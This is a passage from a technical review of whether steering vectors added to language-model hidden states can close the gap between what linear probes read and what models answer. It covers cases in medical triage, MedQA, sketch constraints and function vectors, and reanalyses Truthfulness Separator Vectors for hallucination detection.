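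An edit can add information about a case only if it draws on something about the case that the edited states lack. For example, a vector computed from a second document about the same patient could add information, and the limit would then be the information in both documents together. An experimenter can also add information by accident, by trying several steering strengths on each test case and keeping whichever gives the correct answer. The choice of strength then depends on the label, so the edited model may beat every probe and even the best possible classifier of the input.

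## Adding a fixed vector to correct a model's answers

A fixed steering vector can encode what can be learned about a task from labelled examples, but it contains no information about the particular case being classified. Researchers have nevertheless tried to correct wrong answers with such vectors, usually on tasks where a probe classifies the cases well but the model answers poorly. The vectors have mostly closed little of the gap between the probe's performance and the model's. In the most detailed experiment, that gap was also only about half as large as reported.

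### How to build and apply the vector

The usual method starts with two groups of labelled examples, such as true and false statements. Researchers run the model on both groups, record the hidden states at one layer, and subtract one group's average from the other's:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

They can also train a linear probe on the same states and use its weights, w, as the vector. This vector usually points in a different direction from the difference of means, because the probe takes into account how the states vary within each group.

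To steer, researchers typically add αv at the last token of the prompt and again at every token the model writes.

The effect of a given strength α depends on the scale of the model's hidden states. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the variance of a typical number in the hidden state is about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so an addition large enough to overwhelm Llama would have no noticeable effect on Gemma. Researchers try several strengths because the answers don't change if α is too small and the text is ruined if it is too large. If they report the best result without testing that strength on new cases, they will somewhat overstate how well steering works.

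### Inference-Time Intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that later work followed. They trained a linear probe on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time. They then shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes towards "true" at every token the model generated.

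Steering raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. This is still below the probes' 83.3%, but the tasks differ because the probes judged existing answers and the model had to write its own. The benchmark also counts evasive replies as truthful, and Li and colleagues found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness as they increased the steering strength. They also found that the difference of means worked better as a steering vector than the probe weights.

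### Four attempts to correct a triage model

Basu and colleagues tested whether such edits could correct mistakes in medical triage. They used 400 short patient cases, of which physicians had judged 144 hazardous and 256 benign. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote a free-text reply on whether each case needed action, and a keyword search classified the reply as "hazard" or "benign". The model detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and correctly classified 216 of the 256 benign cases (84%). A linear probe at layer 23 had an AUROC of 0.982.

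The paper tests four methods. The first used a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes part of its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. For each edit, the table counts how many "misses" (hazards the model had overlooked) it corrected and how many "hits" (hazards the model had detected) it turned into misses.

| Edit | Misses corrected | Hits broken |
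|---|---|---|
| Steerling: 20 hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: 20 random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 hazard features raised, layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: difference of means, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: difference of means, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

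The Steerling result is weak evidence about steering, because the model could barely do the task. Its sensitivity was 35% and its specificity 70%, which sum to 105%, and random guessing would give a sum of about 100%. More than 99.9% of its concept activations were below 0.01, so the concepts contributed almost nothing to its answers in the first place.

For the second method, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many learned features. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and raised the top 20. This changed no outputs, and neither did doubling the increase or raising random features instead. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. The result would have been the same if the edit had never reached the model. That seems worth ruling out, because replacing a hidden state with an autoencoder's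 imperfect copy usually changes a few answers even when no features are raised.

The third and fourth methods make nearly the same edit, one layer apart. Basu and colleagues call the third "activation patching" and the fourth a "truthfulness separator vector", a name also used for a method that trains a vector. Neither of their vectors is trained. Both are differences of means, calculated by subtracting the average state of the 79 missed hazards from that of the 65 detected ones. The vector therefore captures the difference between hazards that Qwen detects and hazards it misses, and its cosine similarity with the direction from benign to hazardous cases was only 0.50. They never tried adding the benign-to-hazardous direction, although it is closer to the distinction the probe had learned.

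The vector at layer 23 and strength 10 did best, correcting 19 misses and breaking 4 hits, for a net gain of 15 hazards. It clearly had an effect, since a split that uneven would come up about 3 times in 1,000 if corrections and breakages were equally likely. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because 10 was the best of five strengths and the vector was tested on the same cases used to compute it. At strength 1 the vector corrected five misses and broke five hits, while a random direction corrected seven and broke seven. Changes that small may come from the way Qwen's words were chosen, since Basu and colleagues sampled tokens at random for the original answers but used the most likely token at each step when steering. They ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10.

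### The size of the triage gap

Basu and colleagues describe a 53-point gap between what Qwen knows and what it does, but that figure subtracts a sensitivity from an AUROC. A rough conversion puts both on the same scale. Suppose Qwen's answers come from an internal score that is normally distributed in each class, with the same spread. Then the sensitivity and specificity give the distance between the two class averages, in standard deviations, and the distance gives an AUROC:

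d = z(0.451) + z(0.844) = −0.12 + 1.01 = 0.89

AUROC = Φ(0.89 / √2) ≈ 0.73

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and z is the inverse of Φ. By this estimate, the gap is about 25 points. The gap in accuracy is nearly the same, at 26 points (96.3% for the probe and 70.3% for the answers).

Some of the remaining gap comes from the keyword search. It looked for phrases such as "call your doctor", but the prompt described the user as a care coordinator, so Qwen often wrote phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45.1% to 72.9%. In about 40 of the 79 "misses", Qwen had recommended action in words the first search didn't cover. The better search recovered about twice as many hazards as the best steering vector. The steering result is also harder to interpret, because a vector that only changed Qwen's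 phrasing could have produced some of the 19 corrections.

The dataset also raises a doubt about the probe. One physician wrote half the cases for the study, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme.

| | Hazardous | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

A classifier that used only each case's source, and labelled every physician-written case hazardous, would have an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.83. The probe might have learned to recognise the style of the one physician who wrote those cases.

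Basu and colleagues give no separate probe scores for the two halves, but the overall AUROC limits how much of the probe's performance the source can explain. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of one hazardous and one benign case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranks about 680 of them wrongly. In 8,976 of these pairs, both cases are physician-written. Even if all 680 errors fell among these, the probe would still rank 92% of them correctly. So it must separate hazardous from benign cases quite well within the physician-written half, where every case has the same source. For the real messages, which include only 12 hazards, the same reasoning guarantees only that the AUROC is at least about 0.70.

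Mixing the sources also raises the score of Qwen's answers. On the physician-written cases, Qwen's sensitivity was 47% and its specificity 68%, which converts to an AUROC of about 0.61. On the real messages, its AUROC was about 0.67. Both are lower than the pooled 0.73. The gap between probe and answers on the physician-written cases is therefore at least 31 points by the original keyword search, wider than on the whole dataset.

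None of this shows that Qwen had identified which patients were in danger. A probe of the first of its 28 layers already had an AUROC of 0.96. The probes averaged the hidden states over all the words of a case, and at the first layer that average is little more than a summary of which words the case contains. The probe may have learned from the 400 labelled cases which words indicate a hazard.

Interpreting the steering result also requires its specificity, but Basu and colleagues counted changes only among the hazards. The best vector raised sensitivity from 45% to 56%. If that gain came purely from a threshold shift, the same normal model predicts about 18 extra false alarms and a drop in accuracy from 70.3% to about 69.5%. The experiment can't distinguish such a shift from a real improvement. Either way, the steered model still performed far worse than the probe, which under the same assumptions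 would detect about 97% of hazards at Qwen's original specificity.

### Steering a chain of reasoning

A push towards "hazard" has a definite meaning in triage, but multiple-choice answers are harder to correct with one vector because the right option changes from question to question. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested this kind of correction with Llama 3.1 8B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

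The correction targeted a type of failure that Liu calls overthinking. The model writes ten solutions to each question, and if at least six are right, the long wrong ones count as overthinking. By this definition, the model can already get these questions right by trying again. Liu trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each wrong solution to tell overthinking from other failures. It was 71.6% accurate, against 66.7% for always guessing "other". The abstract calls the 71.6% balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, but the balanced accuracy reported in the paper is 62.3%. A probe for the easier task of telling overthinking from correct solutions reached 81.5%.

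Liu then tried 29 combinations of vector, layer and strength on 1,273 new questions, with vectors from both differences of means and probe weights.

| Edit to Llama 3.1 8B | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Vector for the type of failure detected, one layer | −0.2 |
| The same, three layers | +0.2 |
| The same, five layers | −1.6 |
| Vectors from the end of the question | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| One vector shared by all failure types | −12.1 |
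| Overthinking direction removed | −3.6 |
| A random direction removed, average of ten | +0.3 |

None of the gains was statistically reliable. In the three conditions where Liu compared the full answers, steering still changed 38–56% of them, and the changed answers tended towards one option. On Qwen 2.5 7B, nine settings each moved accuracy by less than a point in either direction.

The tests could have missed a gain of a point or two. The 95% confidence interval for the table's first row runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Liu argues that 29 near-zero results together make a true gain of 2.5 points almost impossible, with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, but that figure assumes the tests are independent, even though they share a model and a set of questions. The results do rule out anything close to a full correction.

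Liu also checked that the editing code worked by using it to change how often the model refuses requests. At the best setting, a vector made from 20 harmless and 20 harmful prompts raised refusals from 4 to 9 of 50 borderline requests. Pushing away from refusal had no clear effect. Seven requests drew more refusals under the push toward refusal than under the opposite push, and none drew fewer. This shows that the edits affected the model, but the effect was modest for a behaviour that other researchers have steered easily, and it came from later layers and higher strengths than the medical tests used.

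### The overlap explanation

According to Liu, the overthinking signal is readable but useless for correction because its direction overlaps with directions the model needs for reasoning, so steering the model along it does as much harm as good.

The evidence is partly geometric. Liu computed one vector for each of three types of failure and averaged the three. The component perpendicular to that average made up only 11.9% of the overthinking vector's squared length, compared with 99.9% for the refusal vector. Liu suggests that a vector with a high percentage is easier to steer with because it disturbs less.

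The comparison is somewhat unfair to the overthinking vector because it is one of the three vectors in the average, so some overlap is built in. When Liu shuffled the failure labels, the perpendicular share was still only 37% on average. Adding the refusal vector to the average changed the figures to 33.5% for overthinking and 85.1% for refusal. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions would have a perpendicular share of about 99.98%, but nobody would expect it to steer anything. A high share may mean that a vector doesn't affect the model's reasoning, but it can't show that the vector does anything useful.

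Removing the direction gives more direct evidence. Liu replaced each state h at layer 16 with h − (d·h)d, where d is the overthinking direction scaled to length 1. This sets the state's component along d to zero. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, as 177 right answers became wrong and 131 wrong ones became right. Removing random directions did no harm on average. (Liu's abstract calls this method LEACE, but LEACE is a more elaborate technique for erasing a concept than the simple projection Liu used. A variant of the projection that adjusted for the spread within each class lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which could be chance.) So the direction seems to matter for getting answers right. That fits the overlap explanation, but as Liu acknowledges, the direction could also itself be a necessary part of correct reasoning.

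The timing of the signal suggests a simpler reason for the failure. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy of 54.4%, barely above chance. The signal appears as the solution goes wrong. The hidden state may then show that there is a problem, but knowing this doesn't identify which of the other options is right.

### Steering one class into another

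In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) studied a task where the probe does identify the right answer. They gave eight language models text descriptions of engineering sketches, which listed shapes and their coordinates. The models had to choose the relation between two shapes from eight options, such as parallel, tangent or no constraint.

Linear probes scored between 0.68 and 0.73 on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights every class equally. The models' answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34, where chance is 0.125. Mistral 7B gave the same answer 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's preference among the labels, the eight-class equivalent of shifting a threshold, raised the scores only to between 0.14 and 0.38.

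The probes had far more task information than the models, which saw no labelled examples. A classifier trained on the raw coordinates, without a language model, also reached about 0.70. The probe's score is therefore weak evidence that the models had computed the relations, but it shows that their hidden states contained the answer in linear form.

For three of the models, Liang and colleagues computed the vector from the average "no constraint" state to the average "parallel" state. They added it to the tokens describing the two shapes, at layer 4 or at the layer where the probe did best. At the highest strength, between 0% and 7.0% of the 200 test answers changed to "parallel". With random vectors of the same length, 0.5% to 8.2% did. In a second task, where the vector pointed from "underconstrained" sketches to "well constrained" ones, no answer changed to "well constrained" in any model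 at any strength.

This experiment tested control rather than correction, since changing a correct "no constraint" to "parallel" would have made the answer wrong. The result still matters for correction, because a vector that can't move answers to a chosen class can't move them to the right one. The edit may have failed because it changed only the tokens for the two shapes, and the model produces its answer at a later token. A small amount of retraining on the same task did succeed, so the models were capable of giving better answers.

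### Why a good probe can be a poor steering vector

One difficulty is that the best direction for reading a label from a hidden state differs from the best direction for steering. Suppose the hidden state is h = (y + n, n), where y is the label (0 or 1) and n is something irrelevant, such as the length of the text. The first number alone is a noisy guide to the label, but subtracting the second gives y exactly, so the best probe is w = (1, −1).

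The two classes differ only in the first number, so the difference of means is v = (1, 0). Adding v changes the state exactly as a change of label would. The probe uses the second number to cancel noise, so adding its vector w also lowers that number. The later layers would treat this as a change in length, which is unrelated to the label.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tests this in three language models from different families, with a series of directions that run from a probe to the difference of means:

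w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ describes how the states vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects heavily for that variation and gives a probe. As λ grows, the correction fades and w_λ approaches the difference of means. To compare the directions fairly, the researchers set each one's strength so that they all changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

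For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best probe used a λ near the middle of the range tested, about one to three times the average variance within a class. Its AUROC was 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best at values of λ at least three times higher than the best probe's, and usually ten times or more. The best λ was higher for steering than for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

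Steering along the probe's direction lost much of the effect for truthfulness, but for sentiment it worked about as well as steering along the difference of means. In the sentiment test, directions between the two steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means, but much of that advantage disappeared when the researchers computed the vectors from the same kind of text that they steered.

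A better direction doesn't guarantee better answers. In a further test on factual questions, the researchers steered the three models towards "I don't know". Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points among those they repeated consistently. The researchers also looked at questions where the model's first answer was wrong but at least one of five further attempts was right. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these in the three models, while a random vector corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, so the percentages are imprecise, but they provide no evidence that the vector helped the models retrieve facts.

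### Predicting where steering works

A test that takes little compute can often predict whether a steering vector will change a model's output. Billa's test measured how often the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer's activations, gave the correct next word. Each steering vector was the mean activation on prompts with a chosen answer minus the mean on prompts with other answers. Steering succeeded if it raised the probability of the chosen answer.

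Across 24 pairs of concepts, the lens's best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect, depending on the model. Some of that correlation comes from concepts where both were close to zero. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, it was about 0.5 in two smaller models and at least 0.84 in three others. The lens also helped to choose a layer for steering. For four of five kinds of prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the layer with the highest lens accuracy was the best layer or close to it. For geography, it was three layers away from the best one, and steering there had 0.1% of the best layer's effect.

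A trained probe was no use for this because its score stayed above 93% even at early layers, where steering did nothing. Billa's explanation is that a vector added at a late layer reaches the output almost unchanged, so it raises a word's probability if the output matrix maps it to that word. A trained probe can use any direction that separates the examples, including ones that the output matrix discards.

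Success here again means controlling the model's output. Billa steered prompts towards wrong answers, so that "Big Ben is located in" continued with "the heart of Paris, France". Such a vector pushes every prompt towards the same word, so it is unsuitable for correcting questions with different answers. The lens is also less accurate on the prompts that need correcting, at 0–17% on those Gemma-2-2B got wrong compared with 47–95% on those it answered correctly.

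### Function vectors

Adding the same vector for every question can raise accuracy even when the answers differ, if the vector specifies the task and the model works out each answer. Researchers make this kind of vector, called a function vector, from prompts with worked examples, such as several countries followed by their capitals. They average the hidden states at the end of these prompts and subtract the average for prompts without examples.

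In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks in each of six models. The tasks included naming capitals, forming plurals and finding antonyms. Steering raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 points over the same prompts without it. It worked best where the model already had some success unaided (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has.

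In 10 of the 72 combinations, steering worked even though the logit lens rarely found the answer at any layer of the unsteered model. The clearest case is naming capitals with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88.0% correct answers. In the unsteered model, the correct word was among the lens's top ten predictions in at most 5.6% of cases.

Nadaf's vectors work differently from Billa's, which may explain why they can steer without a readable answer when Billa found that steering needs one. Billa's vectors pushed the model towards a particular word and worked only at late layers, near the output. Nadaf's worked best at early layers, and the later layers then computed a different answer for each input. Applying the output matrix to a function vector gives mostly meaningless words, even for vectors that steer with more than 90% accuracy, so the vectors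 don't seem to contain the answers.

The steered model outperformed the logit lens, which gives only a weak estimate of what can be read from the model's representations. The logit lens is a single method that isn't fitted to the task, and Nadaf applied it to prompts without worked examples. A trained nonlinear probe recovered some of the missing information in five of the ten combinations. For capitals in Llama, the probe's top ten predictions included the answer 39.6% of the time. This is well below the steered model's 88.0%, but the probe was trained on fewer than 100 countries and tested on countries it had not seen, while the steered model could draw on all the geography it had learned in training. Nadaf also reports results for the best strength and layer for each vector, which favours steering, but not by enough to explain a gap this large.

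Adding a fixed vector can make a model's answers more accurate than what some readout methods recover from its unedited states. The results here don't show that it beats a linear probe trained with plenty of labels on a classification task. Triage also differs from naming capitals because the prompt already told Qwen what to do, so a function vector would have had less to add.

Nadaf also applied the logit lens to later layers of the steered models. In Llama, it still found almost nothing on the tasks where it had failed before. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, the vector for naming an object's colour raised the lens's top-ten accuracy from 1.2% to 91.8%. But there are so few common colours that a state that merely favoured colour words would score nearly as well. A control probe trained on shuffled colours reached at least 88% in every model. Antonyms can't be guessed from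 a short list, and the antonym vector raised the score by as much as 100 points for at least one prompt format and layer. Adding a fixed vector at one layer could therefore make answers much easier to read at a later layer, at least with the logit lens.

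## Training a vector to separate the classes in later layers

Function vectors can make answers easier to read at a later layer, but only as a side effect. A more direct approach is to train a vector to separate the classes in the layers after it. Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, trained one to separate a language model's true answers from its false ones. They call the vector a Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), a name the triage study used for an untrained difference of means.

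The model writes its answer without TSV, which is applied only afterwards to help judge that answer. The relevant comparison is therefore between a classifier of edited states and a probe of unedited ones. With the same labels for both methods, TSV scored higher in all eight comparisons that Park and colleagues ran, twice by more than 10 points of AUROC. But they compared it with only one probe, which they seem not to have tuned, and a better probe would probably have narrowed the gap.

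### How the method works

To judge an answer, the method runs the question and answer through the model and adds the same vector at every token of one intermediate layer, giving h + λv with λ = 5. At the last layer, the method takes the last token's hidden state and scales it to length 1. It then compares the result, r, with two prototypes of the same length, μ_T for true answers and μ_F for false ones:

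p(true | r) = exp(κ μ_T·r) / (exp(κ μ_T·r) + exp(κ μ_F·r))

The constant κ is 10. The ranking of the answers depends only on (μ_T − μ_F)·r, so the final classifier is a linear probe of the scaled state, with the difference between the prototypes as its weights.

Training lowers the average value of −log p for the correct label. Gradients pass back through the frozen layers, but gradient descent changes only v. Each class's prototype is a running average, which after each batch becomes 99% of the old prototype plus 1% of the class's average in that batch, scaled back to length 1.

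The standard version needs only 32 labels for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other datasets. After 20 passes over the labelled answers, Park and colleagues add unlabelled ones. They use the current vector and prototypes to estimate the probability that each answer is true, then turn these probabilities into provisional labels (pseudo-labels) with a technique called optimal transport. It chooses all the labels together, fitting the probabilities as closely as possible while keeping the share of true answers the same as in the labelled set. If the probabilities favour "true" for 80 of 100 answers, but only 60% of the labelled answers are true, the method would label roughly the 20 least certain of the 80 as false.

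Park and colleagues keep the 128 answers whose pseudo-labels fit the probabilities best and train for another 20 passes on the enlarged set. Of these pseudo-labels, 95.3% were correct on TruthfulQA and 89.1% on TriviaQA. The second phase raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 80.9% to 84.2%.

### Results with full labels and with few

The main baseline was SAPLMA, a probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell. It is a small neural network with three hidden layers that takes unedited states as input. In the fairest comparison, SAPLMA and TSV were both trained with the true label for every answer.

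| Dataset | Test questions (approx.) | Llama 3.1 8B: SAPLMA | Llama 3.1 8B: TSV | Qwen 2.5 7B: SAPLMA | Qwen 2.5 7B: TSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 204 | 78.2% | 85.5% | 81.7% | 88.7% |
| TriviaQA | 2,490 | 83.7% | 87.2% | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| SciQ (science) | 250 | 77.3% | 88.6% | 81.5% | 84.8% |
| NQ Open (general knowledge) | 900 | 62.8% | 78.0% | 67.9% | 76.2% |

Park and colleagues report standard deviations of at most 0.5 points for these TSV results, but those reflect only the variation across three random seeds. The TruthfulQA results are less certain than they look, because an AUROC measured on 204 test questions has a standard error of roughly 3 points. The 15-point lead on NQ Open comes from a larger test set and is far too big to be chance.

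With 32 or 64 labels, TSV lost between 1.3 and 3.2 points on Llama. It still beat the fully labelled SAPLMA on all four datasets, though by 0.3 points on TriviaQA. Park and colleagues also used their few-label procedure to train two alternatives. LoRA changes the model's weights, and LoReFT trains an edit that depends on the input.

| Method | Trained numbers (Llama) | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TriviaQA |
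|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSV | 4,000 | 84.2% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 79.8% |
| LoReFT | 32,000 | 77.5% | 76.0% | 81.5% | 79.3% |
| LoRA | 3.4 million | 83.6% | 82.0% | 85.9% | 76.0% |

TSV's lead over LoRA on TruthfulQA is within the noise. Its leads on TriviaQA are firmer, but they come from a setting that favours a method with few parameters to fit. The tuning may also have favoured TSV. Park and colleagues chose its layer and other settings using 100 labelled questions beyond the advertised 32, but they report only one configuration of LoRA. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how LoRA would do with thousands of labels.

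### Layer, strength and transfer

On TruthfulQA, the vector worked best when Park and colleagues added it at about layers 4 to 10 of Llama's 32, and results declined when they added it at later layers. This fits the XOR example, where a fixed vector helped only because a nonlinear layer came after it. Within a layer, it made little difference whether they edited the hidden state or the output of one of the layer's components.

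They also tried strengths λ from 0.1 to 10 and found that 5 worked best. They attribute this to a weak vector giving too little signal and a strong one overwhelming the state. However, training can lengthen or shorten v to compensate for any λ, so part of the effect may come from how fast the edit grows during training.

A vector trained on TruthfulQA scored 79.8% on TriviaQA, compared with 84.0% for one trained on TriviaQA itself. Park and colleagues call this strong transfer. The transferred vector did about as well as existing methods that need no training. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned its own answer a lower probability, scored 76.3% without any labels. SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether repeated answers agree, scored 80.2% but took more compute to run than the vector.

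### One probe or the probe ceiling?

Park and colleagues describe a much more careful search for their vector than for the probe. They chose the vector's layer separately for each model and dataset and searched over nine other settings, including the learning rate and batch size. For SAPLMA, they give the hidden layer sizes (256, 128 and 64 units) but not which layer of the language model it read. They report no search over layers, penalties or kinds of probe, and say the baselines used their default configurations.

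According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), SAPLMA's designers trained it for five passes without tuning and compared only five layers. Later researchers have been more thorough. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, swept the layers and used the one with the highest AUROC on held-out data. Tuning matters here because SAPLMA has about 1.1 million weights when it reads Llama's states, so it can easily memorise the TruthfulQA training set of about 500 answers.

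Some of SAPLMA's scores also look too low for a good supervised probe. On NQ Open with Llama, it used roughly 2,600 labels and scored 62.8%, while a probe trained without labels scored 62.6%. On SciQ, its AUROC fell from 77.3% with Llama 8B to 58.4% with Llama 70B. Each model wrote its own answers, so the difference in test cases could explain the fall, but so could a poor choice of layer or settings.

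*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) tests how much the choice of probe matters, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ready-made true and false answers. The table gives average AUROCs on TruthfulQA.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, best layer | 94.0% |
| Logistic regression, middle layer | 92.4% |
| Logistic regression, last layer | 89.5% |
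| SAPLMA, best layer | 90.8% |
| TSV, official code | 81.2% |

The last row doesn't show that ordinary probes are generally better than TSV, because Lee and colleagues gave the probes full labels but ran TSV in its semi-supervised form. They also point out that TSV was built for answers that the model generates, not ready-made ones. Results on the two kinds of answer can differ greatly. When they applied a direction that separated the ready-made answers in Qwen 2.5 7B to generated ones, its AUROC was 47.7%, about chance.

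The test may also have been easy for the probes. Lee and colleagues drew 4,135 examples from TruthfulQA's 817 questions. They don't mention keeping all the answers to a question on the same side of the train-test split, so a probe could have been trained on some answers to a question and tested on others.

The comparison between the two probes is more useful. At the best layer, logistic regression with a strong penalty beat SAPLMA by 3.2 points. A gain of that size would erase or nearly erase three of TSV's eight leads (both on TriviaQA and the one on SciQ with Qwen) and leave more than half of each of the other five. The gain from better tuning could well be larger with Park and colleagues' smaller training sets, but nobody has measured it. TSV has so far beaten one probe, and it is still unknown whether it can beat the best possible probe.

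### Why the score without the vector was so low

When Park and colleagues trained the prototypes without the vector, the AUROC on TruthfulQA was 52.0%, barely above chance, compared with 84.2% for the full method. They take this as evidence that reshaping the states is critical for detection. But SAPLMA scored 78.2% on unedited states from the same model, so those states must contain the information, and the prototypes were a poor way to read it.

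The published settings may explain this. Each prototype starts as a random vector, and each update keeps 99% of its old value. The 32 labelled answers fit into one batch, so the first phase's 20 passes make only 20 updates. After these, about 82% (0.99²⁰) of each prototype still comes from its random start, and about 55% does after 40 more updates in the second phase. The two random starts point in quite different directions, while the average states of true and false answers are probably close together. The difference between the prototypes is therefore close to a random direction, which would rank the answers at about chance.

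When the vector is present, gradient descent can move the states to suit the prototypes, so a random start does much less harm. This explanation assumes that the code matches the paper's description. It fits a result from Lee and colleagues, who scored unedited states by the difference between the two class averages, with no random component, and reached about 82% on their ready-made TruthfulQA answers.

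### What the labels measure

For the main results, Park and colleagues labeled answers with BLEURT, a model that rates how similar two texts are. They counted an answer as true if its similarity to the reference answer passed a threshold (0.5, for example). This can mislabel correct answers in unusual words as false and wrong answers that resemble the reference as true. The comparison is still fair because both methods had the same labels, but it measures how well each method predicts BLEURT's ratings. A detector could predict those ratings partly from an answer's style or length.

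Park and colleagues repeated part of the test with labels from GPT-4o, which judged whether each answer agreed with the references. On TruthfulQA with Llama, TSV fell from 84.2% to 75.1% and SAPLMA from 78.2% to 70.7%. Across two models and two datasets, TSV led SAPLMA by 4 to 20 points, even though TSV had few labels and SAPLMA had all of them. The lead therefore doesn't depend on BLEURT alone. Neither test included a classifier that used only surface features, a type of baseline that beat hidden-state probes in one of Villuri and colleagues' experiments.

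### Later vectors trained for detection

In *Steer-to-Detect*, Liang and Li (2026) trained the same kind of vector to distinguish text written by a language model from text written by people. A frozen Llama model processes the text with the vector added at an intermediate layer. The classifier averages the states of the last quarter of the tokens over the last eight layers and compares the result with two prototypes.

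They also came closest to testing the vector directly against ordinary probes. They trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a small MLP on the same averaged states without the vector, using the same 512 pairs of texts. The test documents were human texts in which a language model had edited some or all of the sentences. The table compares the steered detector with the best probe in each case.

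| Sentences edited | Generator seen in training: best probe | Steered | New generators: best probe | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 92% | 94% | 88% | 90% |
| About 75% | 98% | 99% | 96% | 96% |
| About 100% | 99% | 99% | 96% | 97% |

The vector's advantage was at most 2 points of AUROC. On the half-edited texts from a familiar generator, the MLP caught 50% of machine-edited texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, against 44% for the vector. The probes used only the averaged late layers, so a probe of a middle layer might have done better. Liang and Li acknowledge that their test doesn't separate the effect of the vector from that of the classifier, because the steered and unsteered states went to different kinds of classifier.

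Liang and Li's clearest evidence that the vector does more than shift every case equally comes from 512 held-out pairs. They measured how far the vector moved the averaged states along the line between the prototypes. Human texts moved by −1.67 on average and machine texts by +0.39. The added vector was identical for both, so the difference must come from the frozen layers' nonlinear processing. But they fitted that line to the steered states, so the result may overstate how much a newly trained probe would gain.

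The method's performance also depends heavily on which model processes the text. On another benchmark with the same settings, the average AUROC ranged from 68.5% with Mistral 7B to almost 100% with Falcon 7B. Liang and Li attribute the failures to model states that mix the two classes. They compared the method with ordinary probes only on Llama, so training the vector could equally have failed on states that a probe would classify well.

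*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) reran TSV as a baseline for detecting false answers, then added a training constraint that links an answer's label to the label of the model's own judgement of that answer. This raised TSV's average score from 70.7 to 73.5 with an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 71.9 to 79.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. TSV's standard training apparently doesn't achieve the best classification possible from steered states either.

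### A matched experiment

To test whether a trained vector can beat the probe ceiling, researchers would have to use the same probes, labels and tuning for edited and unedited states. TriviaQA would be suitable because its 9,960 questions allow a large training set. The model would write the answers, and people would check enough labels to estimate the error rate. All answers to the same question would go in the same split.

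The researchers would train the vector on one group of questions and new probes of the edited states on another. If both were trained on the same answers, the vector would separate those answers more cleanly than new ones, and the probes would learn from misleadingly easy examples. Probes of unedited states would be trained on both groups, so that the two methods used the same number of labels. For each method, the researchers would try logistic regression and MLPs at several layers and token positions, with the same number of settings. They would also combine layers, since Lee and colleagues got slightly better results by averaging the predictions of probes at five layers.

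Two comparisons would matter most. Training a new probe on the last layer, with and without the vector, would show whether the vector makes the classes easier to separate there. Comparing the best result with the vector to the best result from any layer without it would show whether the vector improves on choosing a better layer. A random vector of the same length and a vector trained on shuffled labels would serve as controls.

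The researchers would then repeat the test with, for example, 32, 500 and 5,000 labels. If the vector's lead disappeared with more labels, its advantage would be needing fewer of them. If it kept its lead over linear probes but MLPs caught up, it would have made existing information easier to read, as in the XOR example. If it kept its lead over both, the frozen layers can compute something useful that ordinary probes struggle to learn. Liang and Li's small gains suggest that any such lead would be modest on tasks where probes already do well. There is more room for a large lead on NQ Open, where SAPLMA did worst.

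## Edits that depend on the input

A trained vector moves every case's hidden state by the same amount, so any difference in its effect between cases has to come from the frozen layers after it. An edit network computes a separate change for each hidden state, so it can classify the case itself and encode the result in the state. The frozen model and the edit network then form a new trained classifier.

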